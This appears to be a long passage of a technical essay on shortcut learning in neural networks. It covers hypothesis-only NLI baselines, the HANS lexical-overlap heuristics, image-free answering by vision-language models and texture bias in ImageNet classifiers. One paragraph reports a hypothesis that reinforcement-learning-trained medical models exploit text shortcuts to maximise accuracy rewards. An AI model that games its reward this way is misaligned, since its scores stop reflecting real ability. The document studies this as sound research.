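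Tsuchiya also replaced every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. Nobody had trained the networks to work without a premise, yet they scored 66.0% and 56.7% on the easy pairs, where always giving the most common label would score about 37%. They had therefore learned to associate hypotheses with labels during ordinary training. This test doesn't measure how much they rely on that association when the premise is intact, because it leaves them only the hypothesis to use.

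It can even be unclear whether a model should ignore the cue. In the lecture slides *Natural Language Inference*, Potts calls negation a tricky case because denying something is the best way people have to contradict it. Potts still counts it as an artefact because one could build a dataset in which negation was associated with the other labels, and people would have no trouble with it.

### Balancing the cue

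A cleaner test makes the cue useless and leaves the rest of the task intact. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this for a dataset of short arguments. Each item gives a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as "People can choose not to use Google". The model has to choose which of two assumptions connects the reason to the claim. In this example, the right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

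BERT, a language model that Google researchers had trained on large amounts of text, scored 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below people with no training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao, because the items require knowledge about the world that nobody had supplied. They looked at the items BERT tended to get right and noticed words such as "not". In 64% of items, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. When they trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or reason, its best run reached 71%.

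They attributed the other six points to further cues in the reasons and claims, because adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. This is weak evidence because it compares only the best runs. The median score was 67.5% with the assumptions alone, but adding the reason lowered it to 57.4%, and adding the claim lowered it to 50.3%.

Their second test is much stronger. They added a copy of every test item with the claim negated, which made the other assumption correct. A rule that uses only the assumptions gives the same answer for both versions and gets exactly one right, while a model that follows the argument can get both. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on this balanced set, and its best run reached 53%.

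Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Their result supports this for BERT trained on the original 1,210 items. When they added negated claims to the training data, BERT scored above chance again, which they attributed to regularities in how claims and assumptions are paired. A partial-input baseline can't detect such regularities because they span two parts of the input. Words shared between premise and hypothesis are another cue it can't detect, for the same reason.

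### What people expected

In 2015, Bowman and colleagues criticised the SICK dataset for "spurious patterns" that came from its partly automatic construction, and had people write every hypothesis in their own dataset, SNLI. They did not warn that a hypothesis might reveal its label, or test for it. The hypothesis alone turned out to be very informative in SNLI, whereas both studies that tried SICK found no gain from using it alone.

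The work of Bowman and colleagues contained hints of this problem. They had to tell workers not to reuse the same sentence for many captions, which a few had done. If a sentence is false of almost any photograph, a model can predict its label without the caption. They also noticed that models sometimes made errors by relying on word cues as a shortcut for inference.

The clearest recorded expectation, which proved wrong, comes from *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, a project by three Stanford students, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman. They were studying whether photographs help with NLI, and also ran their classifiers on the hypothesis alone. They reasoned from the definition of the task that no correct inference should be possible without the premise, so accuracy should be about 33%. A linear classifier scored 62.1% and a neural network 64.6%, which they called surprising. Potts, who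 co-created SNLI and taught the students' course, dates the project to 2016, two years before the published studies. Anyone who took the bare selection claim seriously would have been less confident in 33%, but would still have needed a reason to think that the hypotheses contained a cue.

Work on visual question answering was making it reasonable to suspect that NLI models might neglect part of their input even when given all of it. In that task, a model answers a question about a picture, and the question alone often makes one answer likely. If most bananas in a collection are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour. Researchers call such regularities language priors. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) found that models often settled on an answer after half the question and did not change it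 when the image changed. Gururangan and colleagues cite this study and a 2017 paper by Goyal and colleagues as evidence that leading systems exploited biases in their dataset.

Research on story completion gave a more specific reason to expect the hypothesis-only result. In that task, a model chooses the right ending for a short story, and people wrote both the right and the wrong endings. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed that a simple classifier could use style to distinguish endings written under different instructions, without seeing the story. SNLI's workers also wrote under different instructions for each label. A reader of this study could have predicted the result and perhaps even one of the cues behind it, negation, which Gururangan and colleagues note had played a similar role in the story endings.

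Others criticised SNLI's method directly. Poliak and colleagues quote a warning from *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) that asking people to write hypotheses can produce biased responses with a narrow range of inferences. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, argued that this method made the dataset prone to amplifying stereotypes. Neither warning was a prediction that a model could answer without reading the premise.

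MNLI nevertheless used the same method, and Williams and colleagues reported no hypothesis-only baseline. In the 2018 version of their paper, they did note that 48% of pairs containing negation were contradictions and that their models might be using this pattern. An earlier draft has no such analysis.

### Prediction or search

By 2018 the researchers had good reason to expect a cue. Poliak and colleagues name the story-completion studies as their inspiration, and two of Gururangan's co-authors had worked on one of them. But this expectation was based on how people write when they follow instructions. Its only assumption about learning was that a classifier can pick up word frequencies, which requires no theory of optimisation pressure.

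Whether running such a baseline counts as a prediction depends on what the researchers commit to. They commit to the cue being in the hypothesis but not to which cue it is, and the lists of telling words came afterwards. The test can fail, as it did on four of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, so it is more than a search that always finds something. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) observe that researchers discovered many biases by using intuition and expertise to design such tests. "Guided search" is probably a fair description of the method, which is more specific than the tank story and less specific than Zech and colleagues' experiment with pneumonia rates.

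*OCNLI* (2020), which describes a Chinese NLI dataset, provided new data to test the explanation from workers' habits. Negation words again stood out in contradictions, as someone who knew the English results would have predicted. The researchers also asked each writer for three sentences per label instead of one, hoping to push them beyond the easiest case. Although they knew about the cue, they had not found a way to weaken it, because the change made labels easier to predict from the hypotheses alone.

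### Answering without the image

Partial-input tests are now common for models that take both text and images. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish benchmark with one test that leaves out the image and another that leaves out the question. The test without the question is based on earlier findings that language models can often pick the right option from the answer choices alone.

Models can score well on questions about an image without seeing it. *VMMU* (2025) reports that commercial models averaged 51.5% on Vietnamese multiple-choice questions without the visual evidence, against 25.9% for guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 64.0%. On the medical questions in *MedQA-MM* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters that saw only the question and the options scored 53.75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a model of the same size, scored 58.3% when it also saw the image. Scores without the image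 are lower on other benchmarks. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the images cut Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 53.9% to 36.5%, where guessing gives 25%, and two other models fell slightly below guessing.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on questions about images without showing it the images. The model did better when researchers asked the question as if the image were there than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A benchmark designer who uses the second method to weed out questions that don't need the image will therefore miss some.

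A paired test in *JMed48k* (2026) shows that the old objection applies here too. It compares the answers to each Japanese medical question with and without the image. Removing the image changed whether the answer was right in 16.3% of cases, but gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so total accuracy barely moved. Someone who looked only at the totals might have concluded that the models ignored the images, when the images were helping with some questions and misleading them on others.

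*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes models that answered questions about X-rays after the researchers removed the X-ray. Mistral-Small-4 kept 86% of its correct answers to questions about whether an abnormality was present, while answering "yes" only 1.6% of the time. Most of its correct answers with the X-ray must therefore also have been "no". MedGemma-1.5 kept 42%, and Gemma-4 declined to answer any of these questions. When the researchers showed Gemma-4 a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, it often replied that there was no chest.

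These cases fit selection reasoning less closely than the SNLI ones. The 2018 networks learned their cues from the training portion of the same dataset, so training had directly rewarded using them. General-purpose models may answer a medical question from medical knowledge, or by ruling out implausible options, which is how *VMMU* explains most of its results. That can make a benchmark a poor test of vision even if training never rewarded models for ignoring its images.

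*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies models trained on medical questions through reinforcement learning, which uses an explicit reward and strengthens whatever behaviour earned it. It hypothesises that models exploit shortcuts in the text "to maximize their accuracy rewards", which is almost purely selection reasoning. After a decade of partial-input results, it was easy to expect that the text would often be enough. The riskier part of the hypothesis is that training for accuracy can make a model's answers depend less on the image, even when the training questions come with images.

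## Language models that relied on shared words

Hypothesis-only tests cannot detect another cue in MNLI, the words that the premise and hypothesis share. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the premise usually entails the hypothesis. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor." A model could therefore answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains no new words, without working out who did what to whom.

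In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) expected models to rely on shared words. They gave reasons based on the training data and built a test that could have proved them wrong. Their study probably comes closer than any other in this literature to predicting a particular shortcut in advance.

### The argument from the loss

The argument is that if a heuristic (a rule of thumb) gives the right answer for most training examples, the loss function "provides little incentive" to learn how to handle the harder ones. McCoy and colleagues made this selection reasoning specific by naming three heuristics and counting how often each one works in MNLI.

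Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. This fails for the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", but the doctor danced, not the actor. Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept", but leaves open whether the artist slept. Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so each row of the table includes the rows below it.

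| Heuristic | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it | Share that support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the heuristic than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can handle those by learning a separate rule about negation and keeping the heuristic for everything else.

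The phrase "little incentive" fits the training data. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so the exceptions make up 0.07% of them. If a model made a fairly confident mistake on every exception, with a loss of about 2 each time, its average loss would rise by little more than 0.001.

By the same arithmetic, though, adopting the heuristic would reduce the loss very little, since the supporting pairs are only about 0.5% of the data. The bare selection claim doesn't predict the heuristic either, because a model that understood the sentences would get both the supporting pairs and the exceptions right. To predict the heuristic from these counts, one also has to assume that comparing words is easier to learn than working out the grammar, which makes this a case of the easy-cue claim. McCoy and colleagues came close to saying this when they wrote that the heuristics would attract learners "without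 strong linguistic priors".

### The HANS test

To test whether models had learned the heuristics, the researchers generated 30,000 pairs of sentences from templates and called the set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Each heuristic has 10,000 pairs and gives the right answer for half of them. The pairs for a broad heuristic leave out those that a narrower one covers, so in the lexical overlap pairs the hypothesis is never a subsequence of the premise. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis because it sounds absurd.

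A model that interprets the sentences correctly should do well on both halves, and one that has trouble interpreting them should score near 50% on both. A model that uses the heuristic will get nearly all of one half right and nearly all of the other wrong.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches up words and ignores their order. ESIM reads the words in sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammar, and combines phrases by following it. BERT, the pre-trained language model that Niven and Kao also tested, was among the best available. The last three columns of the table show accuracy on the pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

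| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the pairs where the heuristics work, no model scored below 93%. People recruited online got 76% of a sample of HANS right, so some of the sentences are hard, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. Difficult sentences alone would not make a model score close to zero on one half and close to 100% on the other.

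BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Earlier tests had shown that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. But it got 0% of the subject-object swaps right, like the doctor and lawyer example above. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the examples in MNLI had not shown how this knowledge bears on inference.

### How much of it was a prediction

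Other researchers had suspected word overlap before McCoy and colleagues did. In 2018, Dasgupta and colleagues tested NLI models on comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, where swapping the two animals changes the meaning but not the words. In the same year, Naik and colleagues found evidence that models relied on overlap by adding the phrase "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the right label. McCoy and Linzen had also run a pilot study on one kind of subsequence. The lexical overlap hypothesis therefore extended a known result, while the other two heuristics, in their general form, were newer and riskier predictions.

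The researchers published their expectations and results together, so outsiders cannot check which came first. The pneumonia experiment had the same problem. But the counts are the kind of independent ground Keynes asked for, because anyone could have made them from the training data before training a model.

McCoy and colleagues also expected the heuristics because of how each architecture represents a sentence. A model that ignores word order should adopt lexical overlap, one that reads in sequence should adopt the subsequence heuristic, and one that uses parse trees should adopt the constituent heuristic. This reasoning predicted the results much less well. DA behaved as expected, but it could hardly have done otherwise, since it cannot see word order. ESIM, which reads in sequence, would have got the misleading lexical overlap pairs right if it had used only the subsequence heuristic,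 but it scored 1% on them. SPINN, which uses parse trees, should have done worst on the constituent pairs but did best on them. After seeing the results, McCoy and colleagues reasonably explained that every model failed on all three heuristics because the heuristics are so closely related, and called this unsurprising.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" also infers from SPINN's higher scores on subsequences and constituents that MNLI contains some signal against the heuristics, which a model with the right inductive bias can use, since all the models saw the same data. SPINN is weak evidence for this because it was more inclined than DA or ESIM to answer "non-entailment" in general, including where that was wrong. On subsequences, it gave that answer for 6% of the misleading pairs and 4% of the others, and this two-point difference is no better than DA's or ESIM's. On constituents, the difference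 was four points for SPINN and zero for DA and ESIM. BERT's was 14 points, which supports the inference better, but BERT had learned from far more text than MNLI.

### A hundred runs of the same training

The BERT result came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the run 100 times. Each time, they fine-tuned (further trained) the same pre-trained BERT on the MNLI dataset. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT that outputs the label, both of which were random.

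The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, and any two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. Their accuracy varied far more on subject-object swaps, from 0% to 66.2% with a mean of 19%, and on misleading pairs with a prepositional phrase, from 4% to 76%. The earlier finding that BERT got none of the swaps right was therefore partly due to chance.

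This is a serious problem for selection reasoning, because the training pairs, loss, architecture and pre-trained weights were the same in all 100 runs, so any prediction based on them would have been the same for every run. The prediction that a model will just compare the words fits the model that got every swap wrong, but not the one that got two thirds of them right. A difference in reward could not explain the difference in behaviour either, since the models' ordinary scores were within about a point of each other. Selection reasoning could at most have forecast how often each outcome would occur, and neither paper derives such a forecast.

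The original prediction still did well as a claim about averages. The models averaged 28% over all the misleading lexical overlap pairs, and the best reached 55%, barely above chance. Results also varied little on the other two heuristics, where no run scored above 14% on misleading subsequences or 24% on misleading constituents.

The MNLI counts may help explain why only one category varied so much. HANS's lexical overlap pairs exclude subsequences, so the matching MNLI count should too. Of the 1,073 MNLI pairs that remain, 189 (18%) contradict the heuristic. The share is about 5% both for subsequences that are not constituents (14 of 284) and for constituents (58 of 1,062). The runs therefore varied most in the category where exceptions were most common. But this explanation also came after the result, and it fits only three data points.

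McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the loss has many local minima, which are parameter settings from which any small change makes the loss worse. A learner with only a weak inductive bias can reach many of these equally easily, so where it ends up depends on chance. As a remedy, they suggested models with stronger biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models to see how the minima are arranged. For two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, they computed the loss of the mixtures αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low throughout, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss, but if it rises in between, a ridge separates them.

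The models fell into two clusters, with ridges between them. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the misleading lexical overlap pairs, and the rest averaged 30.1%. On MNLI itself, the averages were 83.9% and 84.4%. Juneja and colleagues call the larger cluster "generalizing", which overstates its performance, since guessing would give 50% on the misleading pairs. The larger cluster tended to do worse on misleading constituents. Its models seem to have learned enough grammar to recognise a clause, but then treated the clause as entailed by the premise. The two clusters therefore partly reflect different heuristics.

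More training does not reliably move a model to the other basin. The researchers also followed models as they trained on a different task, recognising paraphrases. Models near the boundary between the two clusters sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those deep inside either cluster moved further into it. Chance early in training can therefore have a lasting effect.

The ridges separate the models only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths between the two kinds of model along which the ordinary loss hardly changed, and models on those paths did badly on lexical overlap. Evidently, many solutions that rely on shared words have an equally low loss, but training often reached other solutions. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, showed no clear clusters and did better on HANS.

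### Changing the counterexamples

Selection reasoning better predicts what happens when the training data change. If models use the heuristics because training on MNLI seldom penalises them, adding pairs that contradict the heuristics should weaken them. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the size of MNLI, which were built from HANS's templates but did not appear in HANS itself. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS. DA reached only 26% on pairs with misleading lexical overlap, because it cannot detect word order however much data it is trained on.

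The models might only have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT got 100% of the subject-object swaps right without having trained on any. Before the extra training, it had also correctly accepted that if the authors were supported by the tourists, then the tourists supported the authors. But when the researchers left pairs like this out of the extra training, BERT got all of them wrong. The added data still contained many passives labelled "non-entailment", so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of giving that label to any pair with a passive premise.

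The improvement carried over only partly to Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, which use different words and a different construction. Accuracy on the misleading comparisons rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, did the opposite and removed counterexamples from MNLI to find out why pre-trained models do better on HANS. A network of BERT's design trained from scratch scored 49.9% on HANS overall, which is chance. The pre-trained BERT scored 62.5%, a larger version 71.4%, and the larger version of RoBERTa, which was pre-trained on ten times as much text, 77.1%.

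The pre-trained models had generalised from a few hundred exceptions to the overlap pattern in their training data, rather than simply applying grammar learned in pre-training. When Tu and colleagues removed the "non-entailment" pairs with the most overlap, most of these models also fell to about chance, while removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. Tu and colleagues count 727 pairs in MNLI that contradict lexical overlap, well above McCoy and colleagues' 261, probably because the two groups matched words differently.

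This fits the dynamics account of the cows and camels. A network that relies on a shortcut and memorises the exceptions learns nothing from them about new cases. Pre-training seems to make it easier to find what the exceptions have in common. Longer training also helped. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have left BERT more reliant on the shortcut.

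Pre-training helped much less with a paraphrase dataset in which pairs of questions contain the same words in a different order. The pre-trained BERT scored 36.1% on misleading pairs, while the network trained from scratch scored 40.6%. Tu and colleagues attributed this to the dataset's longer and more complicated sentences, which they thought required more counterexamples than the 247 in the training data. So how easily a model learns a cue depends on its earlier training as well as its architecture.

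Pavlick, who helped create HANS, later predicted with Zhang that training a model on text written by a similar model would strengthen the heuristics (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*). They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to write new MNLI-style pairs, then trained other copies on them. The prediction failed, as accuracy on HANS fell in some set-ups but showed no consistent pattern.

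The forecast assumed that the synthetic pairs would favour the heuristic more than the originals did, but the difference was small. Full overlap was more common in the synthetic pairs, but about 92% of those with full overlap were entailments, compared with 90% in MNLI. When Zhang and Pavlick selected pairs so that overlap matched the label perfectly, accuracy on the misleading pairs fell towards zero. The forecast was wrong because of their guess about the data, although their reasoning about training was sound.

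In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) varied the strength of the cue in smaller steps. Singh sorted MNLI pairs by whether their word overlap was above or below the median, then changed the share of training pairs in which high overlap went with entailment and low overlap with non-entailment. At 99%, a small Llama model scored 95.8% on test pairs that followed this pattern and 81.1% on a balanced set. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 93.7% and 82.3%. The gap grew with the share, as selection reasoning implies, but mostly because scores rose on the pairs that followed the pattern. Accuracy on the balanced set fell only modestly, so even with such lopsided data the models had learned much more than to compare words.

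### Newer models

The original finding has held up for BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT models trained in the ordinary way scored 84.6% on MNLI and averaged 9.5% on the misleading lexical overlap pairs. Scores again varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

Much larger models still show the effect after fine-tuning on MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92% to 93% on MNLI and over 99% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics work, but 39.2% and 45.1% on the pairs where the heuristics mislead. That is much better than the models of 2019, but their overall HANS scores of 69.6% and 72.2% are below the 77.1% that Tu and colleagues got in 2020 from the far smaller RoBERTa, which had the advantage of training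 on all of MNLI and for longer. Gao, Zhang and colleagues then tried a training method that uses a written description of the right approach and of the misleading one, which raised the scores on misleading pairs to 47.5% and 50.3%.

People now mostly use large models by giving them instructions, without fine-tuning them on a dataset like MNLI. This makes the pressure that McCoy and colleagues described much weaker, so one would expect less reliance on the heuristics. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) supports this, finding that large models given a handful of MNLI examples in the prompt were less susceptible to the heuristics than small fine-tuned models, though not immune. Asking the large models to reason step by step could make them more susceptible. *C2PO* (2025) reports that GPT-4, by then an old model, scored 80.1% on MNLI and 65.1% on HANS.

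*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that word overlap could also explain large language models' strong results on inferences from metaphorical sentences, since the models tended to do better on datasets where premise and hypothesis were more alike. This is only a correlation, and longer sentences also correlated with lower scores.

A high MNLI score is still weak evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the sentences, and seven large language models kept 36% to 70% of their advantage over guessing. Nobody seems to have published a HANS score for the strongest models of 2026. A good score would be hard to interpret, because HANS and its templates have been public since 2019 and the models may have trained on them.

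## Image classifiers and texture

McCoy and colleagues tested language models for reliance on shared words because they already suspected it. In 2018, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, several of whom later wrote the overview of shortcut learning, found that image classifiers were biased towards texture, which was close to the opposite of the usual expectation. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, were thought to recognise objects by shape. On this view, the early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, described networks this way in 2015, as did the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, the 2018 paper, calls this the shape hypothesis.

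There was some evidence that networks recognise objects by shape. When researchers visualised what the later layers respond to, they often saw parts of objects. In 2016 Kubilius and colleagues compared networks with people in a long series of experiments and concluded that the networks had learned human-like representations of shape. In 2017 Ritter and colleagues found that networks, like children, rely more on shape than on colour. That result doesn't show whether networks also rely more on shape than on texture, since a network could ignore colour and still recognise a cat by the texture of its fur.

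### Early signs that texture mattered

Other findings fitted the shape hypothesis badly. In 2015 Gatys and colleagues gave a simple classifier a summary of a network's features that records which features occur together but not where. The classifier recognised objects almost as well as the full network. Ballester and de Araújo reported in 2016 that networks were bad at recognising sketches, which keep an object's shape but have no texture.

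Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, came closest to stating the later finding in advance. Networks do very well on new images, yet tiny deliberate changes to an image can make them fail. Jo and Bengio therefore doubted that such networks had learned high-level concepts, and proposed that the networks rely on surface regularities of the dataset. They based this proposal on the known failures of networks, not on an argument about what training rewards. To test it, they filtered images so that the objects stayed the same but the fine and coarse patterns changed. Accuracy differed by up to 28% between test sets that had been filtered differently.

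Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how well a network can classify images from small details alone. They used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and modified ResNet-50, a widely used network, so that it scores each small square of an image separately and adds up the scores, ignoring where the squares are. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, the right category was among this "BagNet's" top five guesses 87.6% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%. Like the hypothesis-only scores for language models, the BagNet's score doesn't show whether ordinary networks rely on these small details.

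### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images in which shape and texture indicate different categories. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. With style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image in the surface patterns of another, they combined these into 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. They used only objects and textures that all four networks they tested could recognise separately.

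The study involved 97 people across nine experiments, but only ten took part in the main version of this one, in which the instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

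This measure leaves out every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50 on these images for *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The model named the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time, so about 40% of its answers matched neither.

In one control, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shape and choose the texture, but these people still often chose the shape. In another, the researchers filled the outline of an object with a texture and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images.

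### Retraining on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues suggested an explanation that matches the easy-cue claim, that networks take a shortcut: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" The BagNets gave them independent evidence that texture was nearly sufficient. They had less evidence that texture was easier, and wrote only that it "may be".

The researchers then tested the explanation by changing the training data. They repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines of objects but made texture useless for predicting the category. Retraining ResNet-50 on this collection, Stylized-ImageNet, raised its shape share from 22% to 81%. The researchers used different style-transfer algorithms for the training and test images, so the network had not simply got used to one algorithm's artefacts.

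Tests with BagNets confirmed that classifying the new data required more than small details. The BagNet that used squares of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet but only 10.0% on the stylised version, where ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

The preference for texture contradicted the prevailing expectation. The researchers who did suspect it had inferred it from earlier experiments, and nobody seems to have derived it beforehand from what training rewards. The effect of retraining, however, followed from the proposed explanation, and it might not have appeared. If convolutional networks could not combine information from distant parts of an image, ResNet-50 would have done about as badly on the stylised images as the BagNets.

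But retraining does not show that texture was the easier cue. Once texture has no connection to the category, a network can score well only by using something else, whatever its reason for using texture before. The bare selection claim is enough to predict that. It would also be enough to explain why ImageNet networks used texture in the first place, if they did so because texture carries information that shape lacks, as the hospital did for the pneumonia detectors.

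### Crops, blur and training objectives

Hermann and colleagues tested directly whether networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using the shape as the correct answer in some runs and the texture in others, and compared how much data and training time each task took. One set of images consisted of Navon figures, large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" were both letters and differed only in size. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet also learned it faster and from fewer examples.

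This counts against the idea that texture is generally easier for convolutional networks. Texture may still be easier in ImageNet, where shapes vary much more than letters do.

Hermann and colleagues found a more specific cause in how engineers prepare the photographs. During training, a network usually sees a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it. They hypothesised that this makes shape less reliable, because a small crop may contain plenty of fur but no recognisable outline. As they expected, all four networks they tried had a higher shape share with crops from the centre than with random crops. For ResNet-50, the share was 28.4% with centre crops and 19.5% with random crops.

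Selection reasoning is most useful when, as here, it gives a falsifiable prediction about which way a specific feature of the training data should push the network. Such a forecast requires detailed knowledge, because the cause in this case was a routine step that descriptions of the dataset would not mention.

Distorting the colours, blurring and adding noise also raised the shape share, which reached 62.2% when all three were combined with larger crops and longer training. The network named the shape in 38.3% of the images, up from 11.7%, so the increase was not just because it had become worse at recognising textures. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

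The training objective seems to have mattered less than changes to the training images. Hermann and colleagues considered whether ImageNet's labels might cause the preference for texture, since many of them are dog breeds with similar shapes. If so, networks trained without the labels should prefer texture less, and some did. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far an image had been rotated had a shape share of 32.3%, against 21.9% for one trained on the labels. Another method without labels had a share of only 14.4%. A third, SimCLR, reached 37.0%, but a network trained on labels with the same colour distortion and blur reached 40.4%.

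Texture seems to carry extra information about dog breeds. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one with more widely spaced filters, which make it rely more on shape. The second network was 3.1 percentage points better on sketches but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds. The spacing may also have harmed it in other ways, but a drop that large suggests that texture helps a network trained on ImageNet classify images even if shape is just as easy to learn.

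Hermann and colleagues also found that networks had learned more about shape than their answers showed, because their final layers made less use of it. A simple classifier using the features in ResNet-50's last convolutional stage could identify the shape in a cue-conflict image 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to identify than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%. These results are some evidence against the suggestion that a network with a sufficient cue is under no pressure to learn much else.

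### Removing one cue at a time

All of this work assumed that the cue-conflict images fairly measure what networks rely on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, making three criticisms of the images and the experiment.

The first criticism is that the textures are not pure. A "chair texture" made from many chairs also contains their contours and colours, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those. The second is that style transfer puts the texture everywhere, including the background, while the shape is in only one place. This favours the texture, because convolutional networks add up evidence from across the image. The third is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that show the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

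The second criticism has good support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background of cue-conflict images. This raised shape bias consistently across 86 models, by about as much as retraining on stylised images had. The control with filled outlines in the original study had also supported this criticism. The third criticism affects only the human score. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with them, so nobody knows how much the icons mattered.

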